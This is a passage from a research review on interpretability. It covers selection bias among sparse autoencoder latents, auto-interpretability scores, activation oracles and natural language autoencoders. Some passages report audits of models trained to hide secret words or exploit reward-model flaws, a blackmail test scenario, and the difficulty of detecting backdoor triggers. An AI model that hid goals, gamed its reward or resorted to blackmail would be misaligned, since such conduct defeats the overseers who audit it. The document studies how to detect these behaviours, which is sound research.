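Automating the work keeps the preference for legible components but makes the resulting losses easier to count. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) takes an attribution graph, keeps the most influential latents, and records how they respond to variations of the prompt. Fixed rules then sort the latents into groups. A latent is dropped unless it meets a group's conditions on at least 60% of the variations, which typically removes 5 to 10% of the candidates. This replaces more than 600 unlabelled latents with 30 to 50 labelled groups. Over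 five prompts, the average share of influence that runs through the remaining latents fell from 0.70 to 0.54, a loss that Birardi accepts for legibility.

Researchers also tend to return to the same examples. Three of Birardi's five prompts, about Dallas, Oakland and Michael Jordan, follow cases in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *ADAG* (2026), which presents another automatic pipeline for grouping and describing the latents in a graph, uses questions about state capitals as its testbed because researchers already understand that circuit especially well. Researchers need problems with known answers to test a new tool. But success on state capitals is little evidence that a tool works on prompts where older methods failed, which Anthropic estimates are the majority.

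### Reasons for choosing this way

Researchers study only some components, most plainly because they lack the time to study them all. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, though checking it takes longer. Single latents are faster to read, but there are far more of them. At one minute each, the roughly 12 million working latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take a person about a hundred working years.

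Safety is another reason researchers choose particular components. Templeton and colleagues describe reducing risks from powerful models as a key motivation for the field, and they deliberately looked for latents related to deception, flattery, security flaws and dangerous knowledge. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues more generally for judging interpretability research by what its explanations enable people to do, without requiring every project to be useful immediately. A researcher who wants to catch a model lying has no reason to sample its latents at random. Selecting latents by relevance differs from selecting them by legibility, because a latent that matters for deception could be very hard to describe. In practice the two overlap, since researchers usually find the relevant latents through their labels.

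Researchers also have reason to start where they can make progress. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the graph method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model before the team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to descriptive biology, in which a microscope's value depends on what people discover with it. They add that pushing the method to its limits showed them more clearly where it fails. On a random sample of prompts, the method would have mostly failed, leaving the team less time to understand its successes.

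Lindsey and colleagues argue that their method makes few assumptions in advance, which leaves room for surprises. This is largely true within a single graph, because nobody has to guess beforehand which latents will matter. But researchers chose the prompts for behaviour they already found interesting, so the surprises are more often about how the model does something than about what it does.

By 2026, researchers regularly started from safety concerns. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers find transcripts where a model behaves in a worrying way and then pick out the important latents active in them. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them "boring". For the safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of latents, much as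 the 2024 team had used negative prompts.

Researchers have also built tools that do some of the filtering for them. A turn-averaged SAE works on activations averaged over a single turn by the user or the model. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary latents and 74% with the averaged ones. Averaging removes syntax and other clutter, but it also removes some of the turn's specific details.

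### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations directly instead of using latents. Researchers then don't have to choose among millions of latents, but they must still decide which activations to describe, what to ask and which parts of the output to believe.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The user chooses the layer, the tokens and the question. In one test, the oracle examined models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For each such test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand, used a separate set of prompts to find the better one, and reported the results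 for that one. This is fair in an experiment, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check which wording works better.

When Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction, although they note that their minimal training recipe probably made this worse. Oracles also tend to answer when they have little evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the concern that an oracle might reconstruct the text around the activation and answer from that, revealing nothing that a reader of the transcript would not know. The paper also finds faults in the standard training conversations and proposes better ones, along with using activations from several layers and tokens.

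An oracle can only answer questions that somebody thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to turn an activation into a short text and another to turn the text back into an activation. Training rewards the two models when the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. The NLAs in the paper explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

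Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, in one case before the prompt contained any obvious hint of it. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to an oracle that would have uncovered this. The case is probably the best argument for using these tools to counter selection effects, although the team examined those transcripts because the model had already behaved oddly. Like others, they also reused the rabbit couplet to introduce their method.

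Researchers who use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) usually have to choose a single layer for it to read. In one audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, an NLA reading a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the idea of those flaws. An NLA reading a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had picked the earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a relevant latent there, a hint that an auditor of a new model would not have. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that for six secret words an ordinary NLA did better with an early layer than with the layer it was trained on. They also built a version that reads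 28 layers at once, which roughly matched or beat the ordinary NLA on nearly all their tests.

**The tokens.** NLAs are slow, and describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. If a fraction $q$ of positions would yield a description of what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor reads $k$ positions at random, the chance of at least one hit is

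$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured $q$, the share of positions that give a relevant description. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for each position in transcripts from four datasets. On three of the datasets, $q$ ranged from 1.3% to 30%, depending on the dataset and the model. An earlier study had read eight evenly spaced positions per transcript. If relevant positions are scattered at random, eight readings include at least one relevant description 94% of the time when $q$ is 30%, but only 10% of the time when it is 1.3%.

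Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of 50 random tokens per response to see whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed. The researchers attributed this to the small number of tokens sampled, since the open remarks took up little of a response thousands of tokens long. Sampling more tokens might not have closed the gap, however, because even descriptions of the tokens next to those remarks did not mention a test.

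Torrielli and colleagues show that a better choice of tokens helps a great deal. Simply ranking tokens by position and role in the conversation usually worked better than using signals from the model's computation. On three of the four datasets, describing 5% of the positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing all of them. The ranking works because each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, so an auditor who relied on the ranking could easily miss a threat elsewhere.

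NLA descriptions contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, which are more likely to be true. This rule gives less weight to anything the model represents only briefly. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. But when a model had invented a fact, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention it. Researchers who look for repeated claims are therefore more likely to notice an invented fact than a secret word.

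Training also teaches an NLA what to leave out. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed the historical period of a text or the technique behind a mathematical answer. Both scores rose early in training and later fell, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that descriptions drop information that contributes little to reconstruction in favor of information that contributes more, even when an auditor would have preferred the former. A short extra training phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but less likely to mention concepts that the experimenters had planted in the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs activations composed as analogies, with one word subtracted. The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely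 the subtracted word. That may well be correct, but the reader learns only the result, not how it came about.

NLAs are also trained to be legible. In early experiments, some began producing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the describing model on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked for the four or five features most important for predicting the next words. This keeps the output readable, but they acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. Researchers can count an SAE's illegible latents because they are listed alongside the others, whereas an NLA describes every activation in readable prose and omits whatever doesn't fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some information in a model, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, may be impossible to put into words, and they are not sure that an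 NLA would detect it.

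## Are the components that get described typical of the rest?

To find out whether the latents in published papers are typical, researchers have to measure how legible the others are. They mostly use the auto-interpretability score, but this score is too high for some kinds of latent, and many latents are never scored.

### How a language model describes and scores a latent

To describe a latent, researchers first run the model on a large body of text, record where the latent fires and how strongly, and pick out some of the passages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used the ten passages with the strongest activation and five from a weighted sample of the rest. A language model then reads the passages and writes a short description, such as "reflexive pronouns and words referring to oneself or others".

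A second model, the judge, then receives the description along with passages that the first model did not see. There are three common ways to score the judge's answers, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) set out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*:

- **Simulation.** The judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. This was the original method, but it is expensive.
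- **Detection.** The judge decides, for each passage, whether the latent fires anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing.** The researchers put marks around certain tokens. In some passages the latent really fires on the marked tokens and in others it does not, and the judge decides which marks are right.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as the probability that the judge ranks a true case above a false one. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

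All three methods test whether a description predicts when a latent is active, so a good score doesn't show that the network uses the latent for anything. A bad score could mean either that the latent has no describable pattern or that the first model failed to find the pattern.

### Why the strongest examples flatter a latent

Suppose a latent fires strongly on mentions of volcanoes in 300 passages and weakly on a mixture of unrelated things in another 9,700. A language model that reads only the 20 passages where the latent fires most strongly will describe it as a volcano latent.

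The score then depends on where the test passages come from. If the active ones are also among the strongest, the judge recognizes all of them, rejects the inactive passages and scores close to 100%. If the researchers draw the active passages at random from all 10,000, only 3% of them mention volcanoes. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the judge's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.03) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.00) \approx 0.52$$

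which is barely better than guessing, although the latent, the description and the judge are all the same.

Researchers use both kinds of test. The detection test in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares top-activating passages with random inactive ones, so a latent like the volcano one would do very well. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the activations into four bands by strength and takes five examples from each.

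Readers also can't judge an accuracy score without knowing the balance of active and inactive passages. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test set of 14 passages per latent: two top-activating ones, ten from the weighted sample and two random ones. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right at least 86% of the time, more than the 82% average they report for a standard SAE. They may have swapped the counts for the weighted and random passages.

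Strong examples can also skew the descriptions a model writes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *SAE Interprets MoE*, which studies a model whose layers are split into specialized "experts". The top-activating passages for a latent were often very similar, so the description repeated their shared wording. The researchers therefore had the describing model work from the five strongest passages and five random ones. One latent fires only on the symbol "<=" in the loop of a binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. Its description was "Binary search loop condition", while a more literal one would have mentioned only the symbol.

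The problem is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could seem to represent one simple concept when they looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly in one collection of text, and a different concept when they used another collection. The same was true of linear combinations of neurons. A clear pattern in the strongest examples was therefore not enough to show what a neuron or combination represented.

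### Networks that have learned nothing can score well

Heap and colleagues tested whether auto-interpretability scores could be used to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model and on several versions with random weights, including the model before any training. They also made a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, so nothing in the input was consistent. They then scored 100 random latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

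In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did worse in the smaller models, and an earlier study of a one-layer transformer also found that the scores separated trained from random. So the test sometimes works, but it failed most clearly on the largest model, and the models people most want to understand are even larger.

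A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can easily learn a latent for that word. "Fires on the word *dog*" is then an accurate description and earns a high score. To see whether this was happening, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

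$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

which is zero for a latent that fires on a single token. In the trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The latents were therefore quite different, but the scores didn't reflect the difference.

Selecting latents by score therefore favours latents for particular words at least as much as latents for interesting concepts. A high average score is also weak evidence of how much of the network's learned computation an SAE has found. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomized version of the model as a baseline.

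The result concerns the scores and doesn't show that SAEs find nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a transformer trained on chess games, where researchers know the correct position of every piece. The researchers could reconstruct the board from the trained model's latents with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialized model. An easy pattern could still inflate the score. At the first layer, where the model holds little information about the board, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares.

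### What the undescribed latents look like

*DECODE* comes closest to assessing every latent in one dictionary. Kim and colleagues built a tool for sorting latents and gave it to three interpretability researchers, along with all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher sorted between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. Depending on the researcher, 45 to 51% of the latents were classed as well explained, and 43 to 46% as firing on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. Most of the rest had a pattern that their descriptions had missed.

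These percentages are rough because the classifiers were not very good. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 latents, using a measure on which a perfect classifier scores 1. The researchers' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the extended ones scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained many ambiguous latents, which the tool was designed to show the researchers, so the classifiers probably did better on ordinary ones. The three researchers also reached similar totals for the incoherent group.

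If about half of a dictionary's latents are legible, a paper that showed only legible latents would overstate their share by a factor of two. In the invented dictionary, where 20% of latents are legible, the same paper would overstate it by a factor of five. But an auto-interpretability score might not have revealed even the smaller distortion. When Kim and colleagues sorted the reference set by scores alone, they classed 58% of the incoherent latents as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The three researchers correctly identified 67 to 87% of the incoherent latents.

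Researchers can also look for a difference by comparing latents that appear in every training run with latents that don't. Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers produce a somewhat different dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did.

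Stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect detection score. This sounds like an enormous difference in legibility, but perfect scores exaggerate small differences. If the judge is right about each passage 95% of the time for one group and 85% for the other, the chances of 14 correct answers out of 14 are

$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85^{14} \approx 0.10$$

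a ratio of 4.7. A gap of ten percentage points per passage would therefore be enough to produce the reported figure.

The descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differed. Gerasimov and colleagues looked only at descriptions that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tor" or containing "div". GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone 88% of the time.

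Many unstable latents are therefore legible, but as spelling patterns. A collection of stable latents would make the dictionary's latents look easier to describe and more often related to meaning than they are. Conversely, a researcher who trains one SAE and finds an appealing latent can't tell from its description whether another run would have produced it. Even a random sample of latents from one dictionary comes from only one of many dictionaries that the same procedure could have produced.

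A third comparison found a much smaller difference. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents were active on a noun in a prompt such as "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow", before the noun. Typically, 20 to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun switched off. These latents usually had slightly lower auto-interpretability scores than the ones that stayed on.

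Bolik and colleagues call this difference weak evidence that current descriptions are worse at capturing latents whose activity depends on the surrounding words. That would make sense, because such latents are hard to sum up in a short phrase. But the difference is small, so sensitivity to context, at least of this simple kind, probably doesn't explain much of the bias.

### Latents that never get a score

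The comparisons above also depend on which latents the researchers were able or willing to test. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) are unusually frank about this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts protein structure, and its SAE latents fire on individual amino acids in a protein chain. To test whether a latent was legible, they used an intruder task that doesn't require a description of the latent. The judge sees five stretches of protein, four in which the latent fires with similar strength and one taken from elsewhere, and must pick the odd one out. Each latent's trials covered both weak and strong firing. A latent passed if the judge was right at least half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

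Jedryszek and Crook tested whether stable latents were more interpretable. Their first comparison found no difference, but it matched stable and unstable latents by firing frequency, which put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. They then sampled 150 latents from a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. Of the 141 that were suitable for testing, 17 (12%) passed.

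In the new sample, nine of the 17 stable latents passed, compared with eight of the 124 others. Jedryszek and Crook warn that they chose the band "with knowledge of where stability helps", so the size of this effect may not be typical of the whole dictionary.

Nor should the 12%. If no latents above the 60th percentile would pass, and those below the 20th would pass as often as the ones in the sample, the share for the dictionary is

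$$0.6 \times 12\% \approx 7\%$$

The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, because nobody tested the rarest latents this way. The pass mark matters even more than the band. If a latent had only needed to do significantly better than chance, 61 of the 141 would have passed.

The test also favoured latents that respond to the identity of the amino acid. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder 36% of the time, slightly more often than the language model judge, at 34%. In the 150 trials where the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other stretches, the judge was right only 15% of the time. A latent that responded to something other than amino acid identity would therefore have had trouble passing, however coherent it was.

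Filtering by stability would have narrowed the sample further. Of the 17 latents that passed, five marked functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. A stability filter would have kept nine of the 17, but only one of these five. In this sample, the latents that are easiest to confirm by retraining are mostly the simpler ones.

In GPT-2, stable latents scored better for interpretability and fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens versus 0.18% for unstable ones. In Boltz-1, the most frequent latents were the hardest to interpret. A sample skewed towards frequent latents could therefore make a dictionary look more or less interpretable, depending on the model. Sampling in neuroscience was consistently biased towards active cells because electrodes found them more easily, but interpretability research has no equivalent rule.

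Very rare latents are a separate problem, because nobody can test a latent that never fires in the test data. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, each text collection had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in all. If a latent fires independently on a fraction $q$ of tokens, the chance that it fires at least once is

$$1 - (1-q)^{320{,}000}$$

The chance that a latent fires at least once in the sampled text is 96% if it fires once in 100,000 tokens on average, but 27% if it fires once in a million. To get about 250 active latents, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 candidates from an SAE for Pythia-160M and 2,000 from one for Apertus-8B, a larger open model. They therefore expected to use only about one in eight of the Apertus latents they sampled. The rest might be just as interpretable, but the published scores do not cover them.

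This kind of gap is fairly easy to close with more text. When Zhuo and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens, all of the roughly one million latents in each of their three SAEs fired at least once.

### How much a score depends on the test

For latents that do get a score, van der Ben and colleagues asked how much that score would change if another team ran the test. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for both models and all four scoring methods they tried.

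They measured consistency by the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, and a $\rho$ near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. When only the random draw of examples changed, detection had a $\rho$ of 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus, and simulation had a $\rho$ of about zero for both. Rewording the descriptions affected the scores much less, with $\rho$ above 0.8 for both methods.

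The average score for a whole set of latents was fairly steady. Mean detection scores for Pythia, for example, ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four text collections. But the rankings of individual latents were unstable. With detection or simulation, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

This has an odd consequence for selection. If a latent scores $s$ on one draw and the average is $\mu$, its expected score on a fresh draw is roughly

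$$\mu + \rho\,(s - \mu)$$

With $\rho = 0.18$, a latent that beats the average by 0.20 should beat it by only about 0.04 the next time. Picking examples by score will therefore exaggerate how well the descriptions fit. But the latents picked may be only slightly more legible than the rest, since most of their advantage was luck. Selection could easily be stronger when a person looks at the examples and chooses those that show something they like.

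Averaging over $k$ independent draws raises the consistency from $\rho$ to $k\rho / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$, so ten draws would bring 0.18 up to 0.68. This takes ten times as much testing, which is hard to justify for millions of latents but easy for the few that appear in a paper.

Some of the variation is legitimate, because a latent that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia and its score should change. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor consistency even between two similar collections of general web text.

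### One description for many latents

A description can be accurate and still fail to distinguish its latent from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed labels that experts wrote by hand for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The paper reports 722 labelled latents, although its totals for the two models add up to slightly more. These latents had only 235 different descriptions. The most common, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents, and 82% of the latents shared a description with at least one other.

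The usual scores don't penalize a description for fitting many latents. If "plural nouns" predicts when a latent fires, it gets a good score, even if it would predict a hundred other latents equally well. The experts noted differences that the short label left out, such as that some of these latents fired mainly in scientific text, some in algebra and some in several languages. McCann proposes testing a latent's description on passages where either that latent or a similar one fires, but not both. A description that fitted both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

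The sample probably makes the problem look worse than it is in a whole dictionary. The labels came from a project on circuits, and one of its main tasks was matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, so it is unsurprising that many of the latents concerned plural nouns. The 101 latents also came from 18 layers. McCann treats latents in different layers as distinct by definition, but Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can persist through several layers, in which case the SAE for each layer may learn it again. Some of the 101 latents may therefore represent the same feature.

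A latent can be legible without being fully understood. One labeled "plural nouns" counts as legible under any of the usual tests, but a researcher can't learn from the label why the model has so many similar latents or how this one differs from them. A description that included these details would be longer and harder to get right, so the pressure for short descriptions and high scores discourages it.

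### Are random latents still better than neurons?

The best reply to these concerns is that Templeton and colleagues found even random latents easier to interpret, on average, than random neurons. That result is good evidence that an SAE gives researchers units that are easier to describe than neurons, which was the main reason for building one.

The comparison with neurons is weaker evidence about the typical latent, because latents can be more legible than neurons even if most latents are illegible. If 20% of the latents in a dictionary were legible and only 5% of the neurons were, random latents would clearly win the comparison, but a paper that displayed only legible latents would still give a very misleading picture of the dictionary.

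The comparison also relies on an auto-interpretability score, and SAEs can score well even when the underlying network is random. Part of the latents' advantage may come from sparsity alone, since a unit that fires on a few related tokens is easier to describe than one that fires on nearly everything. Repeating the comparison on a randomized copy of the model would show how large that part is. If the latents outscored the neurons by as much on the copy, their advantage would be little evidence of what Claude 3 Sonnet had learned.

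A better estimate of the legible share would not need a large sample. If half of a dictionary is legible, a random sample of 100 latents gives the share with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

so the estimate will usually be within ten percentage points of the truth. The three researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues took between 45 and 56 seconds per latent to decide whether its descriptions were adequate. At that speed, one person could judge 100 latents in about an hour and a half, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

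## How much of a model's activity do learned features leave unexplained?

A random sample of latents can show what an SAE's dictionary is like, but not what the SAE failed to capture. Researchers can measure how much is missing by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activations, though the answer depends a good deal on which measure they use.

### Variance and prediction loss

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

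$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the SAE's squared error, averaged over many tokens. The denominator is the error from always using the average activation $\bar{x}$ as the reconstruction. FVU is 0 when the SAE's reconstruction is perfect and 1 when it is no better than the average. Explained variance is $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$.

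The FVU can be low even when the errors are fairly large, because the formula squares them. If activations typically lie 10 units from their average and the reconstruction typically misses by 4 units, the FVU is 4²/10², or 0.16. The SAE then explains 84% of the variance, although its typical error is 40% of the activations' typical distance from their average.

Researchers also measure how much worse the model predicts text when they replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and run the later layers on it. They record the increase in the model's loss. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

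The two measures can disagree, because FVU doesn't measure how an error affects the model's output. McDougall and colleagues found similar FVUs for their SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs of Gemma 3, but the residual stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything that later layers receive from earlier ones, while an error in one MLP's output affects only one of the contributions to that stream.

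Many papers turn the loss increase into a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the SAE is 2.2, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

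In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They consider the compute figure the more natural measure.

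Newer SAEs score even higher. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports cross-entropy scores of 0.991 to 0.993 for SAEs on the open model Qwen3-8B, where 1 would mean the SAE leaves the model's outputs unchanged. These scores don't show how much training compute the missing 0.7 to 0.9% corresponds to.

### Early figures and dead latents

The three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The share of dead latents, those that never fired in the test sample, rose from about 2% in the SAE with 1 million latents to 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. So although the largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, only about 11 times as many fired.

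A latent can die during training if its input to the ReLU becomes negative for every token. The ReLU then outputs zero, and small changes to the latent's weights don't affect the loss, so training can't revive it. Gao and colleagues mostly solved this by adding a second loss term, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error the other latents leave. They also initialized each latent's encoder weights to point in its decoder direction. Only 7% of the latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

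*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, used the same kind of extra loss term and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of them. Dead latents are still common without such a term. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents on each token, on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had 131,072 latents. With $k = 32$, 88% of the latents were dead and the SAE explained 51% of the variance. With $k = 128$, 80% were dead and it explained 66%.

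Keeping latents alive doesn't guarantee a better reconstruction. Chaudhry and colleagues designed an SAE in which only 39% of latents were dead, but with about 126 active latents it explained just 47% of the variance.

The legible share of a dictionary also depends on whether dead latents are counted. If half of the working latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were legible, they would make up only about 17% of the whole dictionary.

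### Error that more compute does not remove

Gao and colleagues studied how the error falls as researchers spend more compute on training an SAE. For GPT-4, the best fit was

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of what it took to pretrain GPT-4. They first rescaled all activations to the same length, so this is the FVU of the rescaled activations.

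The second term shrinks so slowly that halving it takes roughly 3,800 times as much compute. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.24. An SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave almost 15% of the variance unexplained, if the formula held that far beyond the SAEs actually trained.

The first term, 0.09, doesn't shrink. Gao and colleagues weren't sure such a floor should exist, but including one made their formulas fit substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, or in the extreme case, noise. Noise here means variation between inputs that has no pattern for the SAE to learn, not variation between repeated runs of the same input.

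Letting more latents fire on each token lowers the floor but makes the code less sparse, so the floor isn't a fixed property of GPT-4. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Even an FVU of zero would not prove that the SAE had found anything meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. Researchers would learn nothing from such a dictionary, even though it would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token.

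### How one direction can hide the error

Some of the best figures from 2026 are misleading, for reasons Delisle and Tan (2026) explain in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAEs they trained account for 99.6% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.96% in Qwen-2.5-7B, far above the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

In many language models, a few of the numbers in the activation vector become enormous on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations make attention heads attend to those tokens. They also stretch the activations along the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

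If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance, the FVU is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

An SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total FVU is about $(1-w)$ times the FVU of everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $1-w$ is about 1/890, so the total FVU is only about 0.04%, even though the SAE left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

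Across the models tested, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1) unexplained. These SAEs were small and trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger ones trained on more text would probably leave less. Removing PC1 from the training data and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards reduced the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

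Whether published figures have this problem depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Delisle and Tan compared the FVU outside PC1 with the total FVU for several sets of released SAEs. The median ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2 it was 2.1, so an SAE with a total FVU of 10% would typically leave about 21% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

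For Qwen-Scope the ratio was about 99, but this is partly unfair because the Qwen team excluded extremely large activations from training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the test, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

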